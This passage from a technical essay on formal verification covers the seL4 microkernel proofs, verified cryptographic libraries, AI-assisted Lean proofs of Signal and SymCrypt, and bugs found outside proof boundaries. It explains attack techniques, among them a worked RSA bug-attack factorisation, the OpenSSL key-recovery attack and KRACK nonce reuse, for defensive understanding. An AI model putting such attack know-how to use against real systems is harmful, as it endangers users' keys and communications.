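Integrity limits what a component can write, and confidentiality limits what it can learn. Ordinary refinement may not preserve confidentiality. For example, a specification might let a program print either 0 or 1, with no rule for choosing. An implementation that prints one bit of a password refines this specification, since 0 and 1 are both allowed. Each run looks correct on its own, and the leak appears only when one compares two runs with different passwords and sees different output.

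A theorem about confidentiality must therefore relate pairs of runs. Toby Murray and eight colleagues from Heiser's group proved such a theorem for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C, and described it as the first complete one for a general-purpose microkernel. Let s ≈q t mean that component q can see no difference between kernel states s and t. Take two such states in which the same component d is about to run. If the policy lets d pass information to q, assume also that s ≈d t. In simplified form, the theorem is that for every state s′ that can follow s, and every state t′ that can follow t,

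s′ ≈q t′.

If d has a password that the policy does not let it share with q, then s and t may contain different passwords, and q still cannot distinguish s from t after d has run.

The word "every" solves the refinement problem. A specification that can print either 0 or 1 fails the condition, because even identical states can lead to two results that q can distinguish. If a specification passes, its refinements also pass, provided they reveal nothing to q that the specification left out, because removing possible outcomes cannot create a new pair that differs. The drawback is that the specification cannot leave open any choice whose result a component could observe. The abstract scheduler of 2009, which could pick any ready thread, would fail this test.

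The proviso is a real restriction. In their earlier proof of integrity, Sewell and colleagues warned that the abstract model might hide sources of information that exist in the C code, and the hardware has further sources. The theorem covers information that passes through what the kernel stores, but not timing channels. It also applies only between the security domains of seL4's domain scheduler, not between every pair of threads a developer might choose. These domains are groups of threads with their own turns on the processor.

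Klein and colleagues explained that availability, the guarantee that one component cannot starve another, follows partly from integrity and confidentiality together, because isolated components cannot take each other's resources. Integrity and confidentiality do not guarantee that a component gets an answer in time, so the researchers relied on a separate analysis of how long each system call can take in the worst case.

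### What the proof cost and what it found

Heiser's group spent about two and a half person-years designing, writing and testing the kernel, and about 20 proving it correct. Eleven of those 20 went on the proof itself and nine on reusable tools and libraries. Klein's later total of around 25 person-years includes exploratory work that the team did not use. The finished proof had 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2018), in *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel*, put all the proofs at over 500,000 lines.

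The security theorems took less work than the proof of functional correctness, because the team could prove them about the specification instead of the code. Integrity took about ten person-months. In *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014) put the cost per line of code at $362 for functional correctness and $78 for the security proofs. They thought a similar project could now cost about half as much.

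The claim that this is cheaper than older ways of getting high assurance rests on a doubtful comparison. In *Correct OS kernel?*, Klein generously estimated the cost of the proof at $6 million. He compared this with $87 million for certifying seL4 at EAL6, one level below the top of the Common Criteria, using a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line. In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, he used $1,000 per line for the same level, as did Potts and colleagues. At that rate certification would cost $8.7 million, and the saving shrinks from a factor of 14 to about 30%. Both certification estimates come from people who wanted industry to adopt the method, and Klein conceded that the comparison was not entirely fair, because certification involves more than verification.

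Changes to the kernel require further proof work. A new system call that bundled a few existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. A faster way of replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code but broke invariants that the whole proof depended on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. This work makes a verified kernel slow to develop, although developers no longer have to change it to fix implementation bugs, a common reason for changing a kernel.

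The proof of the C code found 144 more bugs in the kernel after earlier methods had found 16. Before verification started, the developers had debugged the kernel, students had used it in projects for more than six months, and the team had run a static analyser, which searches source code for suspicious patterns. The analyser found two of the 16 bugs and raised hundreds of false alarms. By then the kernel was running everything the students wanted.

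Most of the bugs in the C code were simple slips, such as typos or code that nobody had updated after the specification changed. In one place the code tested for "no interrupt" by comparing a value with zero, although the Arm interrupt controller signals it with 255. Klein wrote that almost all of the C bugs could have crashed the kernel or created a security vulnerability. Heiser's group, in an account that Klein also signed, wrote "many" instead of "almost all". The team had found the deeper mistakes earlier, while proving the design, and had fixed about 150 problems in the design and another 150 in the abstract specification.

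These numbers support the premise that unexamined behaviour may hide flaws, since the proof found nine times as many bugs as everything before it. They are weaker evidence that testing could not have found the same bugs. Klein wrote that the team had not tested the kernel extensively beforehand, so the numbers compare a proof that took years with fairly light testing. But the bugs left for the proof to find were mostly in rarely used features. Ordinary use is slow to expose such bugs, while an attacker can target them directly.

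### Which kernel has which proof

"seL4" is the name of a family of kernels, one for each combination of processor and settings. Slides on the seL4 website put the number of possible combinations nearer to 1,099,511,627,776, which is 2^40, than to the 700 in the title of the talk. Only a few have proofs. The project's current list, seL4's *Verified Configurations*, gives the following:

| Processor | Configuration | Finished proofs |
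|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | Sabre Lite board; no floating point or hypervisor mode | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, binary correctness, system initialisation |
| Arm, 32-bit | IMX8MM board; floating point | Functional correctness |
| Arm, 32-bit | TK1 and Exynos5 platforms; hypervisor mode | Functional correctness |
| Arm, 64-bit | Tegra X2 board; floating point and hypervisor mode | Functional correctness (integrity in progress) |
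| RISC-V, 64-bit | HiFive board; no floating point or hypervisor mode | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| x86, 64-bit | Floating point; no hypervisor mode | Functional correctness |
| Arm, 32-bit, and RISC-V, 64-bit | Extensions for mixing critical and less critical real-time tasks | Correctness of the design only (C code in progress) |

Only the first row has the full chain of proofs from security goals to machine code, and it describes a 32-bit processor. RISC-V may have the full chain too. Heiser (2021) announced in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* that the RISC-V proof had reached the binary, a first for any 64-bit design. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* also includes compilation among the finished RISC-V proofs, but the current list does not. On x86, which runs most of the world's servers, the proof stops at functional correctness of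 the C code and excludes the fast path, a hand-optimised route for common messages. For the Arm configurations with finished C proofs, the team also verified the fast path by showing that it gives the same results as the ordinary route.

No multicore configuration of seL4 has a proof, so anyone who runs a single seL4 kernel across all the cores of a modern phone or server is using unproved code. The 2009 team limited themselves to one processor because concurrent code is much harder to reason about, and even then they kept interrupts off during most kernel operations. An experimental multicore version existed by 2014, along with a formal argument that extended large parts of the correctness proof to it. Slides from Proofcraft, a company that works on the proofs, list a verified "multikernel" for multicore machines among its current projects.

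### What the proofs assume

The proof starts only after the kernel is in memory and in a consistent state, so it leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists this along with some 340 lines of Arm assembly code, the hardware itself, and the code that manages the processor's caches. People have reviewed these low-level parts by hand. The proof covers only part of the treatment of virtual memory, the mechanism that gives each program its own view of memory. The team proved that the kernel manages virtual memory correctly for user programs, but the kernel's own memory accesses also pass through it. For those accesses, the team worked out by hand which conditions the kernel must meet and then proved that it meets them, but Isabelle could not check whether they had missed a condition.

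The assumption about devices probably matters most to anyone who builds on seL4. Network cards and disks can often write to memory directly, bypassing the protection that the kernel controls. A driver tells the card where to write, so a hostile driver could have the card overwrite the kernel. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave properly, and seL4's developers conclude that the drivers for these devices need formal verification too. This makes a microkernel somewhat less appealing, because it was supposed to make drivers harmless.

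Many processors have a unit, the IOMMU, that can confine devices the way the kernel confines programs, but none of the verified configurations cover it. Klein noted that the secure access controller needed an IOMMU because its untrusted copies of Linux operated the network cards themselves. The team therefore built the controller on the x86 version of seL4, which had no proof at the time, so its security argument relied on theorems about a different version of the kernel.

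Klein and his colleagues acknowledged that, because the proof covers the kernel's 7,500 lines of C, an attacker who wants to break one of the proved properties has to look for a weakness in the assumptions. The assumptions are a much smaller area to defend than the whole kernel, but they are published, so attackers also know where to start.

### Defects since 2009

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code, or an integrity defect since the proof of integrity. Over the same period, people have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and the compiler, and in mature configurations without a proof, such as multicore. In July 2024, for instance, seL4's developers fixed a bug in multicore kernels in hypervisor mode that let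 a user program crash the kernel through a null pointer. The proof rules out this mistake in verified configurations.

The contrast is impressive because the same people wrote both kinds of code, in the same style and with care. But the project did the counting itself, and the verified code is probably also the older and more stable part, which would have had fewer new bugs anyway. A functional-correctness defect is a departure from the specification, so the count of zero excludes errors in the specification itself. For example, Sewell and colleagues say the team found a small number of access-control violations in the specification before work on the integrity proof began.

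## Verified cryptography: rare errors and proofs of compiled code

Flaws in cryptography can be much harder to find by accident than the seL4 bugs in rarely used features. An arithmetic error can be so rare that no honest user will ever trigger it, but an attacker who knows about it can still use it to extract a secret key.

In *Bug Attacks* (2008), Eli Biham, Yaniv Carmeli and Adi Shamir considered a processor that multiplies just one pair of numbers wrongly. If it works with 64-bit numbers, there are 2^128 pairs, so a random multiplication goes wrong with probability 2^−128. Random testing has almost no chance of finding the error. But an attacker who knows the bad pair can recover the secret keys of several common cryptosystems, sometimes after the machine decrypts a single message of his choice.

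RSA, a widely used public-key system, shows how. Its public key consists of a small exponent e and a number n, the product of two secret primes p and q. Anyone who can split n into p and q can work out the secret exponent d. To decrypt a message c, the owner computes c^d mod n, the remainder when c^d is divided by n. Most programs save time by computing c^d mod p and c^d mod q separately and combining the results. Let q be the larger prime. The attacker picks a c between p and q that contains both of the bad numbers, so that squaring c multiplies them together. He doesn't know p and q, but √n always lies between them, so he starts from there. The calculation modulo q squares c itself, which triggers the faulty multiplication. The calculation modulo p first reduces c to some other number, so its result is almost certainly correct. The combined answer m is then correct modulo p and wrong modulo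 q, so p divides m^e − c but q does not, and the greatest common divisor of m^e − c and n is p.

As a small example, suppose p = 11, q = 17, n = 187 and e = 3, which makes d = 107. The attacker sends 14. The correct results are 9 modulo 11 and 10 modulo 17, but a fault turns the 10 into 11. The machine combines 9 and 11 and returns 130. The attacker computes 130³ − 14, which leaves a remainder of 110 when divided by 187. The greatest common divisor of 110 and 187 is 11, one of the secret primes.

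In *Practical Realisation and Elimination of an ECC-Related Software Bug Attack* (2012), Billy Brumley, Manuel Barbosa and two colleagues carried out a bug attack on OpenSSL, a library that many websites use for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Version 0.9.8g mishandled a carry in its arithmetic for P-256, a standard elliptic curve, but random inputs almost never triggered the bug. During a TLS handshake, the client sent a point on the curve and the server multiplied it by its secret key, in steps that depended on the key's digits. The researchers constructed points that would trigger the bug at a certain step if the next part of the key had one value but not another. When the bug occurred, the client and server computed different shared secrets and the handshake failed. The researchers therefore learned something about the key from whether each handshake failed, and used it to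 construct the next point. With 633 queries, they recovered the whole key of a server that kept the same key between handshakes.

These attacks are the best evidence that a single, very rare flaw can be enough. They are weaker evidence that attackers will *find* such a flaw, because Brumley and his colleagues started from a bug that somebody had already reported to OpenSSL's developers. They also showed that formal verification could have detected the bug.

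### What a proof about cryptography can cover

The OpenSSL bug was a failure of functional correctness, since the code did not compute what the mathematics required. But a cryptographic system can be flawed before anyone writes code, because the protocol itself (the sequence of messages that two parties exchange) may be insecure. To analyse a protocol, researchers usually describe it abstractly, assume that its encryption works, and prove that an attacker who controls the network cannot learn a secret or impersonate anyone.

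The messaging app Signal has had several such analyses. *A formal security analysis of the Signal messaging protocol* first had to extract a description of the protocol from the implementation. Later, when Signal introduced PQXDH, a way of starting a conversation that should withstand quantum computers, researchers and Signal's developers examined it together. Cryspen's *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* reports no serious problem in the design but several imprecisions. For example, the protocol uses two kinds of public key, and its specification did not rule out passing off the encoding of one kind as the other, which could in theory break the protocol. The team checked that nobody could exploit this in Signal's code, but a different program that followed the same specification might have been vulnerable.

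Functional correctness concerns the code that carries out the protocol's calculations. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, give a small example from ML-KEM, a new standard for agreeing on keys that quantum computers should be unable to break. ML-KEM calculates modulo 3329, so its code often has to reduce a number x below 6,658 to its remainder. To avoid a division, the code multiplies by R = 1,290,168, which is 2^32/3329 rounded up:

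quotient = ⌊x · R / 2^32⌋, result = x − 3329 · quotient.

The theorem is that for every x below 6,658 the result equals x mod 3329 and nothing overflows. Rounding R up adds less than a millionth to the quotient. That is too little to push it to the next whole number, because x/3329 is always at least 1/3329 below that number. If the programmer had rounded R down to 1,290,167, the code would be wrong for only one of the 6,658 possible inputs, returning 3329 instead of 0 for x = 3329. A tester could find this error by trying every input, but 256-bit arithmetic, as in OpenSSL, has too many inputs to try them all.

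Code with correct arithmetic can still read past the end of a buffer, so memory safety is a separate requirement. The compiler for the programming language Rust enforces most of it automatically, while verified C code needs a proof.

A program with all these properties may still reveal its key through how long it takes to run. Cryptographers therefore want the program to execute the same instructions and access the same memory addresses whatever its secret values are. A fairly simple check on the source code can enforce this by marking some values as secret and rejecting any branch, comparison or array lookup that depends on them. Bhargavan, in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, notes that such a check prevents timing bugs in the source code, but not leaks that the compiler introduces or attacks on the processor's internal workings.

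Karthikeyan Bhargavan and his colleagues found one such timing bug, KyberSlash, while they were verifying their own Rust code for Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM. To recover each bit of a message, many implementations took a secret-dependent number x from 0 to 3328 and computed

⌊(2x + 1664) / 3329⌋ mod 2.

This gives the right bit for every x. But on some processors the time a division takes depends on the numbers involved, so an attacker who measured it could learn something about x and eventually recover the key. The same division was in the designers' own reference code and in PQ-Clean, a public collection of post-quantum implementations. Neither comparing outputs nor proving functional correctness would have revealed the flaw. The team found it because they also verified secret independence.

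Three older projects cover different parts of this. HACL\* is a library written in a C-like part of F\*, a programming language with a built-in proof system. Its developers proved memory safety, functional correctness and secret independence, then translated the code into C. Firefox, Python and the private-network program WireGuard use it, according to Ho and colleagues. EverCrypt combines code from HACL\* with verified assembly code behind a single interface and chooses the fastest version for the processor. Fiat-Crypto has a narrower scope but directly addresses bugs like OpenSSL's. It generates code for arithmetic modulo a given prime, with a Rocq proof that the arithmetic is correct. The generated code has no branches or table lookups that could depend on a secret. Google uses it in BoringSSL, its version of OpenSSL.

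None of the three proves a protocol like Signal's secure, and people who adopt them don't always use all of the verified code. Ho and colleagues write that adopters of EverCrypt commonly kept their own unverified code for detecting processor features and choosing between versions. Apple has combined formal verification with testing in its corecrypto library, which it says runs on more than 2.5 billion devices. One of its verification tools cannot handle messages of arbitrary length in ML-DSA, a digital signature standard, so Apple tests those cases thoroughly instead.

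### The proof about Signal's library

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a proof that runs from Signal's security goals down to machine code. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) presented the method, AlphaProof Code, in which AI agents write proofs and the proof assistant Lean checks them. The team examined libsignal, Signal's core library, and a companion library called spqr. According to VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026), they compiled both with the standard Rust compiler for 64-bit Arm processors running Linux, then reasoned about the resulting program.

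The four-week project began with researchers and several AI models turning Signal's security goals into formal specifications, all of which human experts reviewed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents wrote a Lean model of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set, and of registers, memory, system calls and Linux processes. About 1.2 million lines of Lean check the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million check the program's individual instructions. Most accounts give the total of 6.5 million lines, although the summary of DeepMind's own announcement puts it at "over three million".

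The team proved ten theorems about confidentiality, authentication and security after keys are stolen. The theorems cover PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation. In a ratchet, every message has its own key. A one-way function turns the current chain key k into a message key and a new chain key k′, and the phone deletes the old keys. A thief who steals k′ cannot run the function backwards, so he can't read earlier messages, a property called forward secrecy. He could compute later keys from k′, but the two phones also keep exchanging fresh random values, from which they derive new secrets to mix into the chain. Once he has lost access to the phone, he can't derive these new secrets or compute the keys that depend on them. This recovery is called post-compromise security.

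Theسcope of a post-compromise security guarantee depends on what the theorem covers. Said and Morio (2026), in *From Specs to Apps*, modelled Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web and confirmed a known counterexample, in which a conversation as a whole does not always recover from a compromise in either app. A conversation can use several sessions, each with its own ratchet, and Signal's rules for creating and choosing sessions prevent some stronger forms of recovery. A theorem about the ratchet in one session can therefore be true without guaranteeing the recovery that users expect for the whole conversation.

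Verifying the compiled program removes the need to trust the Rust compiler for that binary, just as checking the kernel's binary removed the need to trust gcc for seL4. The team did not verify the Android or iPhone apps, although Kohli and Chaudhuri, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), wrote that the proof reaches "the exact code running on devices". The team expects the results to carry over only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. Even then, a phone app compiled separately will contain different machine code, so the compiler has to be trusted again.

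The proof also excludes group chats, the use of one account on several devices, side channels and key generation. A phone that chose predictable keys would lose all the protection that the theorems describe. Tom's Hardware adds that a malicious version of the app could copy messages without contradicting the proof. The proof does not cover WhatsApp either, although some headlines suggested that it did. WhatsApp uses its own modified version of libsignal, and Said and Morio found undocumented differences between the two.

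Lean checks the 6.5 million lines of proof, so nobody has to read them. But according to Libnanews' *Signal*, people still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description. That is only about a 250th of the length of the proof, but about three times the length of the C code in the first verified seL4. If one of those lines describes an Arm instruction wrongly or states a security goal too weakly, Lean will still accept the proof. The agents also picked out about 1% of the material for people to look at.

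Schneier (2026), citing *WIRED* in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, reports that the analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it covered. That could mean that the code was sound or that the specifications were too weak to expose anything. To test whether the method could tell good code from bad, the team put two long-fixed Signal bugs back into a copy of the library. For both, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was *insecure*. This is much better evidence than a failed attempt to prove it secure, which could simply mean that the prover was not good enough. But two bugs are a small sample, and both were already known. Even if the team had drawn them at random, specifications that caught only a quarter of such bugs would have had a one-in-16 chance of catching both.

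DeepMind's researchers concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and reported that most of their effort went into specifications. They found that writing specifications for real code also severely tested the published descriptions of the protocol. In another project, developers also worked with AI agents on xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Their paper, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), reports that changing existing specifications took longer than anything else. When they tried to prove that typing "echo hello world" at the console produces the right output, they found that their descriptions of the system calls were too weak. They discovered such gaps one at a time, and each correction could affect many other files.

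Four weeks is very short compared with the 20 person-years spent proving seL4, but the researchers acknowledged a head start from earlier verification of smaller parts of Signal's code, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). That earlier work is part of Signal Shot, a public project that Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers launched in April 2026 to verify the protocol and eventually the whole app. Google would not disclose the cost of its proof and told *WIRED* that the approach needs a lot of computing power.

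Kohli and Chaudhuri also claim that nobody had previously verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol by any method. Whether that is true depends on how one reads the claim. More than a decade earlier, researchers at Inria and Microsoft had proved security properties of miTLS, an implementation of TLS. TLS is at least as widely deployed as Signal's protocol, but miTLS was a research implementation, and its proof did not cover machine code.

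### Proving the arithmetic underneath

The Signal proof does not cover the low-level primitives, such as the functions that encrypt a block of data or do the arithmetic behind a key exchange. It represents each primitive by a contract that states what the function does, and it assumes that the underlying cryptography is sound. A bug like the one in OpenSSL could therefore make a primitive violate its contract and go unnoticed.

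Ho and colleagues worked on these primitives in SymCrypt, the Windows cryptographic library that Microsoft is gradually moving from C to Rust. A tool called Charon extracts an intermediate form of the program from the Rust compiler, and a second tool, Aeneas, translates it into mathematical functions in Lean. Aeneas can remove pointers because Rust restricts which parts of a program may change a piece of memory. The team also copied the official standards into Lean, line by line where possible. AI agents then proved that the translated code meets those standards.

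| | SymCrypt | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Code examined | 16,680 lines of Rust | Compiled AArch64 program |
| Main theorems | Functional correctness, safety, no crashes from failed runtime checks | Ten security properties of the protocol |
| Primitives | Proved | Assumed |
| Side channels | Excluded | Excluded |
| Rust compiler | Trusted | Not trusted for this binary |
| Lean code | 237,160 lines | About 6.5 million lines |
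| Reported effort | A few dollars per line of Rust | Four weeks, cost undisclosed |

Nearly half of the Rust code, 7,439 lines, belongs to experimental implementations that Microsoft does not distribute. The core specifications are only 2,827 lines, far easier to review than Signal's 26,000. But people also have to trust Charon, Aeneas, the Rust compiler and the team's descriptions of 133 special processor operations. The team compared many of those descriptions with real hardware.

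The SymCrypt proofs exposed mistakes in the code. One was in SHA-3, a standard hash function, which scrambles data into a fingerprint. When a program requested the output in several pieces and one piece began in the middle of an eight-byte word, the code wrote the next words over bytes it had just produced. The error did not occur when a program requested all the output at once. Another mistake was a runtime check in ML-KEM that required an intermediate number to be less than 3329, although the number could equal 3329.

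The most dangerous bug was in FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM. After decrypting a message, the receiver encrypts the result again and compares the new ciphertext with the one that arrived. If the two differ, somebody may have tampered with the message, and the receiver must return a value that reveals nothing about the decrypted secret. The code merged all the differences into a 16-bit number D, which is zero only if the two match, then computed D − 1 as a 32-bit number, shifted it right by 8 bits and kept the lowest 8. If D = 0, the subtraction wraps to 2^32 − 1 and the result is 255, which means "equal". But if the ciphertexts differ in all 16 bit positions, D is 65,535, and shifting 65,534 right by 8 bits also gives 255, so the code would treat a forgery as genuine. Shifting by 16 bits instead gives zero for every D from 1 to 65,535.

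Unlike OpenSSL's bug, which was rare, this one appears with nearly any two long, unrelated texts that use all 16 bits, so a single test with a badly wrong message could have exposed it. Honest messages hardly ever trigger it, because the two texts match. SymCrypt's developers had found the SHA-3 bug by testing different implementations against each other, and an outside audit had found the wrong check in ML-KEM. At least two of these three mistakes were therefore found without a proof, which counts against the claim that proof is necessary.

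Testing could not have shown, however, that one loop in ML-KEM always ends. The loop fills a table by drawing pseudo-random numbers from 0 to 4095 and discarding any that are 3329 or more, so it would run forever if it never drew enough smaller numbers. The agents formalised an argument by Manuel Barbosa and Peter Schwabe that this cannot happen. The generator repeatedly applies a permutation to a state of 1,600 bits. Because there are finitely many states, it must eventually return to its starting state, which contains 43 groups of three zero bytes. Each group yields two zeros, which the loop accepts, so every full cycle adds at least 86 numbers and the table of 256 is full after a few cycles. The cycle may be astronomically long, so the proof gives no useful bound on the running time. An agent wrote the 1,400-line proof in less than an hour.

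Verifying all the Rust code from scratch would cost some $50,000, or about $3 a line, compared with $362 a line for seL4's functional correctness. The two figures are not really comparable, because the SymCrypt estimate seems to cover the AI models but not the experts who built the tools, transcribed the standards and reviewed the theorems, and because the code is quite different from a kernel. The speed-up within the project is more informative. The team first spent about six months verifying the part of ML-KEM that multiplies polynomials. By the end, an agent could formalise, implement and verify another whole algorithm in about a week, with a few days of human review.

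Neither project verifies all of Signal's cryptography from the protocol to the primitives. Signal takes its ML-KEM code from libcrux, a library that Bhargavan and his colleagues verified separately in F\*. Researchers have since found vulnerabilities in libcrux. The F\* proof covers Rust source code, while DeepMind's Lean proof covers compiled code that is supposed to behave as its contracts describe. Anyone relying on both has to make sure that the F\* proof establishes what the Lean proof assumes.

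## Attacks and bugs outside the proof: unverified code and wrong specifications

The vulnerabilities in libcrux are part of a record of failures in verified software that dates back to at least 2011. Researchers have repeatedly looked for bugs in verified software by testing it or reading its code, and they have usually found some. How much such a bug weakens the claim that proof is enough depends on what the developers had proved and whether the mistake was inside or outside the verification boundary.

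### A verified compiler under random tests

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with random C programs generated by their tool, Csmith. These programs avoid everything that the C standard leaves undefined, so each must have the same meaning under every correct compiler. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared a checksum of the program's variables. If one checksum differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it had probably translated the program wrongly. This comparison meant that the researchers didn't have to work out the right answer in advance. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and they found bugs in every compiler they tested.

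One of these compilers was CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and his colleagues had verified in Rocq. They had proved that a compiled program behaves only in ways its source allows, but at that time the proof left out part of the front end, which reads and simplifies the C text. Csmith found wrong translations in this unproved part. It also found that CompCert could emit instructions for the PowerPC processor with a number too large for its 16-bit field. The formal model of the processor lacked this limit because the developers relied on the assembler, which runs after the compiler, to reject such numbers, and it did.

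Csmith found no wrong translations in CompCert's proved stages in about six years of processor time, although it had found such bugs in the corresponding stages of the other compilers. This is very good evidence for proof, because Csmith tested the whole compiler without regard to which stages were proved. CompCert also attempts fewer optimisations than the other compilers, which may explain some of the difference.

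### Three verified distributed systems

In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or a server crashes. The protocols for this are easy to get wrong, which makes them good candidates for proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three systems with proved protocols: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the shim, the unproved layer that connects the proved code to the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the tools that ran the proofs.

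Verdi's shim had to reload a server's saved data after a crash. If it could not open the file, it proceeded as if there were no saved data. But opening a file can also fail because the operating system has temporarily run out of a resource, and then the server would start without its old data and give clients wrong answers. The proof assumed that recovery restores what the server had saved. Bugs in the verification tools were in a way more alarming, because IronFleet's build program could report a successful verification after the solver had crashed.

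The researchers were looking for broken assumptions, so their failure to find protocol bugs is weaker evidence than the six years of testing with Csmith. Their more useful finding may be that the bugs were concentrated in a small part of the trusted computing base, mostly where proved and unproved code meet. They wrote tests for these places, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

### KRACK: a true theorem about something else

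In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, which describes KRACK, an attack on the WPA2 standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. Researchers at Stanford had proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. They wrote the proof by hand, and it covered the protocol's design, not the code that implemented it.

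When the device receives the third message, it replies with the fourth and then installs the key. An attacker positioned between the device and the access point blocks the fourth message. Having received no reply, the access point sends the third message again, and the device reinstalls the same key. Installing a key also resets the counter that numbers the device's packets. WPA2 encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of pseudo-random bits that depends on the key and the packet's number, so after the reset the device encrypts new packets with streams it has already used.

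The combining operation is XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Suppose the device encrypts the letter H (72 in ASCII) with the stream byte 90, which gives 18, and later encrypts N (78) with the same byte, which gives 20. When the attacker XORs 18 and 20, the stream byte cancels out and leaves 6, which is also 72 XOR 78. If he guesses that the first letter was H, he computes 72 XOR 6 = 78 and reads the N. Network traffic contains a lot of guessable text, so attackers can often do this on a large scale.

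None of this contradicts the 2005 theorem, since the attacker never learns the key and cannot pose as either side during the handshake. The Stanford model covered how the two sides agree on a key but left out the step where a device installs it, so nobody had stated or proved that a device installs each key only once.

Extending the proof down to the code would not have helped either, because the standard required devices to accept the repeated message. A device with a machine-checked proof that it followed the standard exactly would still have been vulnerable. Windows and Apple's iOS ignored the repeated message, contrary to the standard, so they were not vulnerable to this form of the attack, though they were vulnerable to a variant against the key for group traffic.

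### Nine bugs in unverified cryptographic code

The most detailed recent case against a verified product is *Verification Theatre* (2026) by Nadim Kobeissi, who runs the consultancy Symbolic Software. It describes thirteen vulnerabilities across libcrux and hpke-rs, a library that implements HPKE, a standard for encrypting data to a public key. Kobeissi places nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Both libraries came from Cryspen, the company of Karthikeyan Bhargavan and his colleagues. Some accounts instead name CE Labs, a spin-off that took over Cryspen's cryptographic engineering in June 2026 (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026).

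Both sides have a commercial interest. Cryspen advertises support for libcrux and promises high assurance. Symbolic Software sells security audits, and three months after its first criticisms it released hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs. Readers can still judge the dispute on its merits fairly easily, because the code is public and Cryspen has fixed many of the bugs.

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, not Kobeissi, reported the bug that set it off. In November 2025 he reported that the same seed produced different ML-DSA signing keys on an Arm server and on a Mac. Some Arm processors have an instruction that speeds up SHA-3. For those without it, libcrux had a substitute in ordinary code, which passed the wrong arguments. According to GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, this corrupted the hashes and led to incorrect shared secrets and invalid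 signatures. Nobody had proved the substitute correct, and running the library on a second kind of machine was enough to expose the bug.

hpke-rs had a bug much like the length check that wraps. It numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter and used the number to make a nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key. There was a check for overflow, but Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) points out that it compared the counter with a value no 32-bit number can reach. In a release build, the counter would silently return to zero after 4,294,967,296 messages, and the nonces would repeat, with consequences like those of KRACK. At a thousand messages a second, that takes about 50 days with the same key. Few applications would get there, but a tester would be unlikely to get there either.

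In another case, the bug was in unverified code that called a verified decryption routine. The routine correctly returned an error when somebody had tampered with a message, but the calling code crashed the whole process instead of passing the error on. The correct error handling was commented out on the next line. As a result, a single malformed message could stop a server.

The largest gap in verification was in ML-DSA, where Cryspen had selected 27 low-level modules for verification but left out the code that signs messages and checks signatures. An ML-DSA signature includes a list of numbers, and the checker must reject the signature if any of them is too large. The limit for the smallest set of parameters is 130,994, but a programmer had doubled one constant, so libcrux used 262,066. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) shows that the signature format cannot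 encode a number above 131,072, so the check could never fail. Honest signers never exceed the true limit, but a malicious one could produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other software rejected. Cryspen fixed the bug in March 2026.

The nine bugs vary in seriousness. One discards five of the 256 random bits in an Ed25519 signing key, though Symbolic Software concedes that the remaining 251 are still too many to guess. Another, according to Kobeissi, made messages in Signal's post-quantum ratchet fail to decrypt, because two versions of the code ordered the bytes of a number differently. All nine support Kobeissi's complaint that users could not tell what the proof covered, but they don't show whether proved code can fail.

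### Four bugs in specifications and proofs

Kobeissi's other four findings bear directly on that question. Two are in the specification of ML-KEM, the standard for agreeing on keys. To save space, ML-KEM compresses a number between 0 and 3328 into d bits, where d is 1, 4, 5, 10 or 11, and later expands it again. Expanding x means multiplying it by 3329, dividing by 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round a division in this way, one first adds half the divisor, so the standard requires

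⌊(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋,

whereas Cryspen's specification had

⌊(3329x + 1664) / 2^d⌋.

The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down. It is right for compression, which divides by 3329, but somebody had evidently copied it to the wrong place. With d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* says that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d. They do for the first four values, but for d = 11 they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

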